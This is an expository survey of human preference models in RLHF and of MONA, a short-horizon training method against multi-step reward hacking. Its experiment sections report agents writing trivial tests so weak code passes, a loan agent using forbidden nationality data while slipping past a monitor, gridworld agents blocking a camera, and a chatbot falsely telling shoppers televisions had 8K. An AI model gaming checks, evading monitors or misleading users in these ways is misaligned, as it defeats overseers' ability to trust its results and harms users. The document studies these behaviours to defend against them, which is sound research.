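Whether a learner needs to look ahead depends on what its labels mean. If a person's choice between two clips reflects only the good and bad events in them, the fitted scores are rewards, and the learner has to add up later rewards. If the choice already reflects where each clip was heading, the scores are closer to advantages, and a learner with $\gamma = 0$ can use them directly. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters add up events. In 2022, Knox and colleagues tested that assumption and found that people also considered where the clips began and ended.

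### Two models of a choice

Both models give each clip a score and pass the difference through the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which is 50% at $x=0$ and approaches 100% as $x$ grows. In the 2017 model the score is the partial return, so the chance of choosing clip 1 is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_t r^1_t - \sum_t r^2_t\Big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in a shorter form. The regret model uses the amount by which the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones:

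$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1)\big)$$

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with an undiscounted task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the 2017 model predicts an even split. But each step away wastes two moves, the step itself and the one needed to undo it, so the second clip has a regret of 4. The first clip has a regret of 0, and the regret model predicts a 98% chance that a person will choose it.

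When actions have certain results and there is no discount, the values in the middle of the clip cancel out, leaving

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

Under the regret model, a rater considers how the clip starts and ends as well as the events in it. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. A rater judging by partial return would prefer the first clip, because only the scrape has reduced the reward so far, while one judging by regret would prefer the second.

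When luck is involved, regret depends on the decision rather than the result. Buying a lottery ticket with poor odds has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins.

### What the choices can reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that if raters followed the regret model exactly and compared every possible pair of clips as often as necessary, their choices would contain enough information to find the best behaviour. Clips made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret, and all other clips have more. The optimal clips therefore rank highest, and together they show which actions are best in every state.

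Choices based on partial return may not contain this information. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. With a prize of 9 it would be worth −0.5, and the agent should refuse. But a rater who always picks the higher partial return ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases. The choices are identical, so the agent can't learn whether to gamble. (Raters who make occasional mistakes reveal more, because they make fewer mistakes when the totals are further apart.)

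Under partial return, comparisons of single-step clips also can't identify the discount factor, because each clip's only reward has weight $\gamma^0 = 1$. The same choices fit every $\gamma$, although different values can make different behaviour optimal. Regret depends on $\gamma$ even for a single step, since it includes the value of what comes next.

These proofs assume ideal raters and unlimited data. In practice, regret is harder to use because the optimal values change whenever the program adjusts the reward it is fitting. Knox and colleagues approximated these values using a set of policies prepared in advance, which worked in small grids.

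### The delivery experiment

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught Mechanical Turk workers a driving game on a 10-by-10 grid. A delivery van loses 1 for each move, or 2 on brick, and gains 1 at a coin or loses 1 at a roadblock. It gains 50 for reaching the destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either ends the episode. The workers learned these amounts as dollars and drove the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

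They measured how well each model predicted choices that weren't used to fit it. The last column of the table converts each loss into the single probability a model would have to give every actual choice to get that loss.

| Model | Cross-entropy loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Ties account for some of this, since no model can have a loss below 0.69 on a tie.

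Knox and colleagues also looked at pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. Among these, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 ($p < 0.0001$). This is stronger evidence against the pure partial return model, which predicts no such tendency.

The researchers then learned rewards from the human choices and measured how well a van would drive if it maximised them. They split the data into equal groups to see how many preferences each model needed. With about 18 to 91 preferences per group, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. With 181 or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better.

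Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of preferences solely to improve partial return's results in this comparison. Without that batch, it produced driving worse than random moves. On the other hand, the workers knew the rules and the map, so they could judge where a clip was leading. Someone watching an unfamiliar robot may have to rely more on visible events.

### Using an advantage as a reward

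Most developers continued to use the 2017 formula. In a 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues worked out what fitting it produces if people judge by regret. Fitting finds a number $g(s,a)$ for each step so that the sums of these numbers predict the choices, but $g$ need not be a reward. If choices depend on sums of optimal advantages, $g$ approximates $A^*$, and a developer who runs a far-sighted algorithm on it is using an advantage as a reward.

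With a perfect estimate, this does no harm. Let $\tilde r$ be any reward function whose highest value in every state is 0.

1. No reward is positive, so no policy can have a positive return, and $V^*(s) \le 0$.
2. The agent can always choose an action with reward 0, so $V^*(s) \ge 0$.
3. Therefore $V^*(s) = 0$ in every state, and
$$Q^*(s,a) = \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] = \tilde r(s,a)$$

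The best action is therefore the one with the highest immediate reward, whatever the value of $\gamma$. The optimal advantage meets the condition, so using $A^*$ as the reward leads to the same behaviour as the original reward.

The learner no longer needs a discount factor, but the labels still depend on how much the rater values future reward. In the corridor, staying in cell 1 has an advantage of −0.081 if the rater uses a discount factor of 0.9. If the rater doesn't discount, the advantage is 0, because arriving later doesn't reduce the return.

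If the learned scores are known to be advantages, an agent can take the action with the highest score. Running a far-sighted algorithm on them wastes computation, although it learns faster than it would from the original reward. When Knox and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward in 100 grid worlds, Q-learning needed less experience to learn from advantages, even estimated ones. An advantage shows at each step whether the action was right, so the algorithm doesn't have to wait for value to spread back from the goal.

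### Loops in an imperfect estimate

An estimate learned from comparisons can easily break the rule that the best action scores 0, because comparisons don't determine the constant added to every score. Suppose the estimate for the corridor is 0.2 too high everywhere. Going forward from cell 1 then scores 0.2 and staying scores 0.119, so a greedy learner still goes forward. But a learner with $\gamma = 0.9$ gets a discounted total of about 0.54 by walking to the goal and 1.19 by staying in cell 1 forever.

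This is another positive circuit, but it comes from treating the raters' judgements as rewards, not from too much praise. It can occur even if the raters judge every clip correctly.

The opposite error is possible if every loop has a negative total, because a far-sighted agent will then try to end the task even when it should keep going, for example when the true reward comes from staying alive. Knox and colleagues therefore predicted that the best loop's total would show whether the far-sighted learner did better or worse than the greedy one. They tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, using computer-generated choices based on regret. The two learners performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of those fitted the prediction. In the other two, both learners were close to optimal.

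So the mistake often did no damage, but the grids had at most ten cells. Knox and colleagues also couldn't explain what makes a loop's total positive or negative, so a developer can't easily predict which error to expect.

One of the two remedies they tried subtracts the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state, so that the best action scores 0. This removed every difference between the learners in 90 grid worlds. But they don't recommend it, because it could change the best behaviour if the raters had judged by partial return. And a developer who is sure that the scores are advantages has no reason to use a far-sighted algorithm.

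The other remedy is to extend any clip in which the task ends early. The program fills the remaining steps with the agent sitting in the end state, where every step earns 0. These steps give the other scores a fixed point of comparison. Raising all the ordinary scores by 0.2 would now make finishing early look worse than carrying on, and the raters' choices can contradict that.

In 30 grid worlds with clips of three steps, the extra steps moved the best score in each state closer to 0 ($p < 10^{-7}$). The far-sighted learner improved significantly with every training set except the smallest, which had 300 preferences, while the greedy learner changed little. One caption in the paper swaps the two learners' results, contradicting the text. The best scores still weren't exactly 0, and Knox and colleagues warn that a bias for or against finishing often remains.

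Hejna and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that people judge by regret and fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. Their method, contrastive preference learning, needs no reward model or reinforcement learning algorithm. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses it for that reason, though it accepts Knox and colleagues' argument that the 2017 method would in principle lead to an equivalent policy.

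### Scores for language models

Language-model developers usually train on single replies, which amounts to setting $\gamma = 0$ over the turns of a conversation. If a reply's score is a reward, this makes sense only if nothing important happens after the reply, which is usually false in a conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that this assumption is unnecessary if the score is an advantage, because the best reply is then the one with the highest score, however long the conversation continues. Interpreting the score this way doesn't change the code.

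The comparisons themselves allow either interpretation. Raters normally compare replies to the same prompt, so the value of the conversation up to that point cancels out:

$$Q^*(s,a_1) - Q^*(s,a_2) = A^*(s,a_1) - A^*(s,a_2)$$

A model learns different behavior depending on whether raters consider the rest of the conversation. In the example of the user whose program keeps crashing, hiding the error message scored 0.9 immediately and 1.1 over two turns, while asking for the error log scored 0.6 immediately and 1.5 over two turns. A rater who considers only the present reply has a 57% chance of choosing to hide the message. A rater who judges by regret has a 60% chance of choosing to ask for the log. Training with $\gamma = 0$ teaches the model to hide the error if the comparisons come from the first rater, and to ask for the log if they come from the second.

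Talking the user into an easier project scored 1.7 over two turns, so it would have the highest advantage if the rater added up the scores, but a real rater might well object to it. With $\gamma = 0$, the rater decides whether a later benefit is legitimate, whereas a far-sighted algorithm would count it automatically.

The argument shows that single-turn training can be consistent, but not that language-model raters judge by regret. Knox and colleagues' human evidence comes from people watching a van on a grid whose rules they had just learned. To judge by regret, InstructGPT's raters would have had to guess what an unknown customer would do next.

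### What the 2017 raters had to judge

Under the 2017 instructions, raters had to consider only events in the clip, which means comparing clips by partial return. Some of the detailed rules are incompatible with regret. If a clip shows only what happens after the agent has died, nothing the agent does makes any difference, so under the regret model the clip has zero regret, the same as perfect play, but raters had to treat it as average. Raters also had to mark a visible death as bad even if the agent could no longer have avoided it.

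In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers can steer raters towards one model or the other, again using the delivery game. Some raters saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these values, then compared clips from the same game or a different one. The simplest experiment changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

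| Method | Target | People (steered / control) | Did choices move towards the target? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes ($p < 0.01$) | Yes |
| Show the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes ($p < 0.01$) | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes ($p < 0.01$) | No, it got worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes ($p < 0.01$) | Yes |
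| Training, different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes ($p < 0.01$) | Yes |
| Training, different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly ($p < 0.05$) | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The question about immediate outcomes most resembles the 2017 instructions, and it did push people towards partial return. The effect was small, but Christiano and colleagues gave much fuller guidance, with a separate list of good and bad events for each game, so their raters may have shifted further that way. The significance tests also compare individual answers rather than people, which makes results from nine or ten people look more certain than they are.

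People seem to revert to regret, though. In the different game, the regret model fitted untrained people's choices better than the partial return model fitted the choices of people trained to use partial return. Training people to use regret had no measurable effect there, perhaps because they were already close to it, or because calculating it tired them out. The 2017 raters therefore probably judged by a mixture of the two, with more partial return than they would have used unprompted. The Enduro raters who rewarded progress towards passing a car fit this description.

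Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, take the results of Christiano and colleagues (2017) as evidence that raters anticipated future reward, because the learned reward models reflected it. But the 2017 paper reported this for robots trained on synthetic comparisons, so the effect must have come from fitting the reward model, not from the raters.

The success of the 2017 agents also doesn't show whether the labels were rewards or advantages. The agents needed a high discount factor if the labels were rewards, but not if they were advantages. In the second case, a high discount factor was still mostly harmless, because the team had removed the episode endings that make a constant error dangerous.

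Raters who follow the algorithm's assumption more closely don't always produce better rewards. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to use partial return in the delivery game, their choices fitted the model better but produced worse rewards. The researchers attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out, which raters had apparently been supplying when they chose in their usual way.

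*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories instead of short clips for a related reason. It argues that labels based on a clip's partial return don't match human judgements. The two models agree on whole trajectories if actions have deterministic results and both trajectories have the same start state and the same end state. But each choice then covers many more steps, so it is harder to tell which steps mattered.

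### Whose future the rater imagines

The regret model assumes that raters know what the best possible agent would do next, but they may be wrong about the environment or expect the agent to make mistakes.

Marklund and Van Roy focus on raters' mistaken beliefs about the environment. In their example, a robot searches a grid for treasure, and a rater approves of moving left because they wrongly believe that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure. An algorithm that uses the real map and is designed as if the rater knew it can explain this approval only by a large reward on the left, which the rater never intended. Their alternative, the bootstrapped return, adds the rater's estimate of future return to the partial return. Learning the reward and the estimate separately keeps the reward correct, because the mistaken belief affects only the estimate. They prove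 this under certain assumptions about how preferences between clips relate to long-run preferences, and confirm it in simulations.

Other researchers make different assumptions about which policy the rater has in mind. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people judge actions by what they expect this particular agent to do afterwards. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret, in which the rater only has to understand how the environment responds to the policy being evaluated.

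Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to written reasoning. They draw on psychology findings about how people imagine outcomes and alternatives to argue that readers judge an unfinished solution by how it is likely to continue. Their method therefore compares the best achievable result with the result expected from the model that wrote the solution. They report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and human-preference data.

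| Model | Score of a clip | Future the rater has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum r$ | None |
| Regret | $\sum A^*$ | The best possible play |
| Bootstrapped return, Marklund and Van Roy | $\sum r + V(s_{\text{end}})$ | Whatever the rater expects, right or wrong |
| Belief-based, Dandekar and colleagues | $\sum A^{\text{belief}}$ | What the rater expects of this agent |
| Kim and colleagues | $-\sum (V^* - Q^\mu)$ | What the model $\mu$ that wrote the text would do |

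Expectations about the agent matter most when a good plan is hard to carry out. The shortest road may run along a cliff, for example, and be safe only for a driver who makes no mistakes. Dandekar and colleagues simulated this in a 7-by-7 grid with computer-generated labels. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels based on a perfect agent led to an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for labels based on the correct error rate. When the agent was perfect, accurate labels led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for labels based on a 50% error rate. With 10% random moves, however, labels based on a perfect agent did better than accurate ones, at 3.11 against 1.47.

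They also had people compare pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it crash, and a third watched nothing. The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 46 from each group, using only the answers given with the highest confidence. Those who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$), though the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the third.

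When the researchers asked what skills the car still needed, people who had seen the crash video gave answers that were more critical of its abilities. This suggests that the video affected their view of the car and didn't only make them more nervous about driving. The result also resembles the virtual-dog experiment behind COACH, in which people judged the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour before they compare clips, and repeating this as training changes what the agent can do.

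## MONA and the return of short-sighted training, 2025 to 2026

If people consider an action's later consequences when they judge it, an agent can learn from their judgements one action at a time. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this idea in a safety method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI model, forecasts how useful an action will be later. Training reinforces the action according to that forecast and the action's immediate reward, and ignores what happens afterwards.

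The method targets multi-step reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as an undesired strategy that earns a high return through several steps, at least two of which are necessary together but not enough separately. For example, a student might get permission to set their own exam and then write an easy one, whereas flattering an examiner takes only one step.

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward. This fails when nobody can tell that the behaviour is bad. With MONA, nobody has to recognise the hack, because the early steps get no credit for the reward they make possible later.

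### The objective

A MONA agent chooses its action by

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the environment and $r^A$ is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. No later reward appears in the formula, so $\gamma = 0$.

In the four-cell corridor, both moves from cell 1 have an immediate reward of 0. An overseer who knows the best policy and discounts by 0.9 gives an approval of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for going forward and $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$ for staying, so the agent goes forward. Adding the immediate reward to each approval gives the optimal action values $Q^*$. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy whenever the approval is this accurate.

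They also prove that the agent can do better than its overseer. Suppose the overseer would go forward in the corridor only half the time, and bases its forecasts on that. Going forward from cell 1 then gets an approval of about 0.67, and staying gets 0.55. The agent goes forward every time and earns a return of 0.81, while the overseer would average 0.61. An agent that copied the overseer would also go forward only half the time. The improvement comes from choosing each individual action better, so the agent still can't learn a plan whose early moves look bad to the overseer.

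MONA's safety argument rests on a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can change that thing and the change can affect the action's training score. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA limits this to the next state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. An agent trained with MONA therefore gains nothing in training by preparing a hack for later, but it still gains by making a bad action look good to the overseer now.

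### Between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning

Developers can also let the agent look a few steps ahead. If we count steps so that $M = 1$ is MONA, the $M$-step version maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} \gamma^k r^I_{t+k} + r^A_{t+M-1}\right]$$

The agent plans over the next $M$ rewards and relies on approval for everything after that. A discount factor gives later rewards gradually less weight, whereas this method can count the next $M$ rewards in full and doesn't directly count any after them.

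A distant reward can still count indirectly when $M$ is above 1. The value of the current action depends on what the agent will do next, and training shapes that next action using rewards one step further on. Farquhar and colleagues think this effect is probably more benign than optimising distant rewards directly, but say it is hard to predict.

An agent with a longer window doesn't always earn more reward. In one example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps leads to less reward later.

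### Writing tests and then code

In two of their three main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, on tasks with two steps. In the coding task, the model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to solve it. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The tests' score counted a tenth as much as the program's.

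Both training methods used the same scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the test-writing step with both the tests' score and the program's score, while MONA credited it with only the tests' score. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the horizon, which the 2020 experiments on decoupled approval did not.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, the MONA agent's program sorted the list, while the ordinary agent's program returned it unchanged. The ordinary agent's tests used only a list that was already in order. Each test was correct, so the scorer had little to penalize.

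Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on held-out tests. The MONA agents also tried some of the easy tests during training but didn't learn to prefer them, because the program's higher score never counted towards the reward for the tests.

The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. They believe this subtly affected exploration. A normally prompted model might find the hack earlier or later than this one did.

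### Loan decisions

The second task used invented loan applications. The agent wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. Another copy of the model acted as a monitor and penalised references to nationality.

The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing income with expenses gave the right answer 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

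Over five runs of each method, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to use the forbidden information despite the monitor, and its score rose above that limit. MONA agents scored about 0.4. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agents did much worse and the MONA agents did about the same. The monitor gave both kinds of agent average penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a developer watching only the monitor would have thought they behaved equally well.

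### The camera gridworld

The third task was a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, after which a camera would see it and end the episode. But if the agent first blocked the camera's line of sight with a box, it could get both boxes into the hole. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box and a penalty of 0.01 for each step. It would take 100 extra steps to cancel the reward for the second box, and an episode lasted at most 50.

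*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from data that the DeepMind team released. Agents trained with ordinary PPO hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

Farquhar and colleagues started some agents from a policy that always hacked, to test whether MONA worked only by keeping agents from discovering the hack. Training with MONA removed the hacking in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch.

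The MONA paper also varied the horizon and the quality of the approval. As the horizon grew, agents went from failing the task to doing it properly to hacking. With noisier approval, they needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. Longer horizons were safe when blocking the camera took more boxes. However, a developer wouldn't normally know how many steps the shortest hack takes and would have to make a cautious guess.

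For the horizon experiment, the paper describes the code as adding approval to the reward at every step, whereas the $M$-step formula adds it once at the end. Over a longer horizon, adding it at every step would count some of the same future several times and might give the agent another reason to prolong the episode, a complication that recalls TAMER. The hack doesn't depend on this, since two boxes earn more than one even without approval.

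The gridworld is weaker evidence for MONA's main claimed benefit than the language-model tasks. Its approval came from the values of a policy trained on the intended reward, which subtracts 1 for a second box, so the approval already reflected that the second box was bad. In the coding task, MONA prevented the hack even though the scorer did not account for coverage, which the agent exploited when trained without MONA.

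Long horizons also don't always produce hacking. In another task, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. Farquhar and colleagues expected agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to learn to collude, and agents trained with MONA not to. The ordinary agents tried several ways of coordinating but settled on bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. The researchers suspect a problem with the training set-up and report the result as inconclusive.

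### Why approval must not depend on outcomes

An overseer could give more accurate approval by waiting to see the outcome. MONA forbids this because an early step could then earn credit for a later hack through the approval, even with $\gamma = 0$. Ngo described the same problem in 2020 under the name semi-myopia.

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the agent, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the result as approval instead of asking a model to judge the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, because training no longer changed the model that made them. But the hacking came back, and the loan decisions depended on nationality again.

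The rule against using outcomes also excludes automatic step labels such as Math-Shepherd's, which depend on the success of sampled continuations.

Between pure forecasting and full use of outcomes, the paper lists six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| | How the overseer decides on approval | What training can still reinforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Only actions that would help the overseer |
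| 2 | Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does | Actions that the overseer can see a use for |
| 3 | Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | Hacks that the predictor foresees but the overseer doesn't know about |
| 4 | Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward they get | Hacks that the overseer completes without realising |
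| 5 | Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator |
| 6 | Lets the agent finish the task in reality and passes the reward back | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce |

The first two constructions differ in whose future actions the overseer imagines. The same difference separates several models of human preference from 2022 onwards. An overseer who assumes they would have to finish the job will reject any plan they couldn't carry out. People can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have made or executed, so Farquhar and colleagues expect the second construction to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments.

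The third shows that a better forecast isn't always safer. Traders in a prediction market may notice a hack, expect it to earn a high reward and bet on it without telling anyone. The overseer would then approve of the action because the price went up.

The frozen copy in the loan task shows the weakness of the fourth construction, since the agent can steer whoever finishes the task. The fifth construction at least gives the agent no reason to exploit anything the simulator leaves out. The researchers left for later work the question of how quickly safety falls down the list in realistic tasks.

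### The argument for hindsight

Forecasts have their own weakness, because an agent can influence them. A shopper may give a chatbot a high rating for finding a television with the right resolution, then learn at home that the chatbot was wrong. In the same month as MONA, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argued that training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes. They recommended judging with hindsight, which they simulated as follows:

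1. A simulated user talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy something.
2. A separate model, called a world model, works out what happens next, such as whether the product meets the user's needs.
3. A judge compares two such conversations, knowing how each turned out.

The world model can simulate the outcome without seeing the conversation. The chatbot then can't improve the simulated outcome by describing the product more favourably, even if the world model makes mistakes.

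Liang and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on about 10,000 comparisons for each of three advice tasks. A larger Llama model served as both the judge and the world model. When the judge gave immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to the simulated users fell. After this training, one chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while a chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the televisions had it.

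The researchers then had 200 people shop with help from the 8-billion-parameter model, half with each version. Participants rated their satisfaction before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements. In the table, the benefit is up to 1 for a suitable purchase (depending on price), −1 for an unsuitable one, and 0 for buying nothing.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
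|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the immediate ratings could not have told the two chatbots apart. On average, shoppers would have done better buying nothing than using the chatbot trained on immediate feedback.

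A false product description is a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't address. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this in their reply to Liang and colleagues. But for very capable models, they think it safer to keep judging by foresight and to improve that foresight with scalable oversight, which means methods for helping people judge work they couldn't easily check alone. They worry that judging by outcomes brings back multi-step hacking.

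Neither side's experiments test the other's concern. In the shop experiments, the chatbot couldn't change whether a television had 8K resolution, so it had no way to tamper with the outcome. The MONA experiments didn't measure how well an agent could persuade an overseer to approve a bad action.

In the earlier example of a user with a crashing program, hindsight would help a rater mark down the reply that hid the error, because the rater would see the lost data. But it might also lead the rater to favour a reply that talked the user into an easier project, because everything then went smoothly and the user seemed happy. Without hindsight, the rater would have to foresee the lost data, but wouldn't be swayed by the user's later contentment.

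Training could therefore plausibly use hindsight for facts that the agent can't influence, such as a product's features, and foresight for everything else. But it is hard to know which facts the agent can't influence, and an agent that can edit files or send messages can influence far more than a shopping assistant can.

### Limits

MONA's protection depends on how much an agent can do in one step. In the coding task, an agent could write a program that recognised its own tests and returned the expected answers, all in a single turn. MONA would not prevent this, although the penalty for long programs made it less attractive. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. They concede that steps might have to be short for a very capable agent, and nobody knows how short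 they would need to be.

MONA may also hurt performance. An overseer has to see the point of an action before approving it, so AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way. Developers who use MONA give up good surprising strategies to avoid bad ones. This makes little sense in Go, where the rules define winning exactly, but more sense for a task such as research, where an impressive result may be wrong in ways that nobody notices.

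The incentive theorem also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because it describes what training rewards, and a language model brings habits and possibly goals from earlier training. A model that already favours some long-term plan could pursue it through steps that each win approval. An agent can also arrive at a hack by luck, if the steps leading to it all look useful. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, because few real-world hacks are likely to be found by accident.

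For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues advised in 2025 against using MONA on the systems of the time. They thought those systems could do only limited harm and that developers could probably detect and patch reward hacking before it became catastrophic. They recommended improving monitoring first.

They made an exception for safety properties where even a low rate of concealed failure would be unacceptable. Their loan results also led them to warn that ordinary training may teach an agent to get past a monitor if developers make the monitor's verdict part of the reward and training passes credit back over a whole task. Under MONA, the agent gets no credit for getting past a monitor to get a later reward.

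### What changed by late 2026

The assumption that developers would catch reward hacking in time looked weaker a year and a half later. Rogero's (2026) report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes hacks that take more steps and often look deliberate. On one coding benchmark, an auditing model judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions came from finding a known answer. OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal systems for over two months before a crash in early July revealed it. The company patched the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models found another way to use the same system.

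The developers there didn't notice the behaviour for a long time, and their fix didn't hold. Farquhar and colleagues had warned that patching could fail in both of these ways. These failures strengthen the case for trying methods that don't depend on detection.

It doesn't show that MONA would have worked. Some of these hacks may fit within a single step, and the report doesn't separate them by how far back training passed credit. The published language-model experiments also had two steps, while a coding agent may take hundreds in one attempt, and the overseer would have to judge each without seeing what it led to.

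The remedies Rogero lists are tests that are harder to exploit, monitoring of models' written reasoning, and inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that hacking is allowed so that it doesn't learn to hack against instructions. None of them shortens the training horizon. No laboratory appears to have announced training a released model with MONA, and research on agents often pursues longer horizons instead. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, uses hindsight to work out how much credit each step of a long task deserves.

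Heath, an independent researcher, made a first attempt in March 2026 to replace MONA's near-perfect gridworld approval with a signal that a developer might really have. Two simple classifiers took the agent's state and action as input. One predicted the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and the difference between the two probabilities served as approval.

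The agent trained with the best learned overseer did not hack, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the original approval. Short training may be the main reason. Heath used between 768 and 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. An agent that usually fails the task has little opportunity to hack, as Heath points out, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety.

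The design also doesn't fully test MONA, which is meant to prevent hacking even when the overseer can't recognise it. The second classifier was trained on labelled examples of hacking, so the overseer could recognise the hack in advance. A stronger test would use an overseer with no prior information about blocking the camera, and train the agent for long enough that it could learn either behaviour.

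### From TAMER to MONA

MONA's learning rule is nearly the same as TAMER's. In both, the agent chooses the action with the highest immediate score, so the score must account for what comes later. MONA also counts an immediate reward from the environment, which TAMER does not use. The main differences are the designers' reasons for setting $\gamma$ to 0 and what the judge is allowed to see.

| | TAMER, 2009 | MONA, 2025 |
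|---|---|---|
| Reason for $\gamma = 0$ | The trainer's feedback already covers later effects, so planning on it is unnecessary | Planning on later rewards can teach hacks that nobody detects |
| What the judge sees | The agent's behaviour as it happens, including the results of recent actions | The action and what led up to it, but not its later results |
| Effect of the judge's limited foresight | The agent can't learn much better moves than the trainer would approve of | The same, and this is also the source of the safety benefit |

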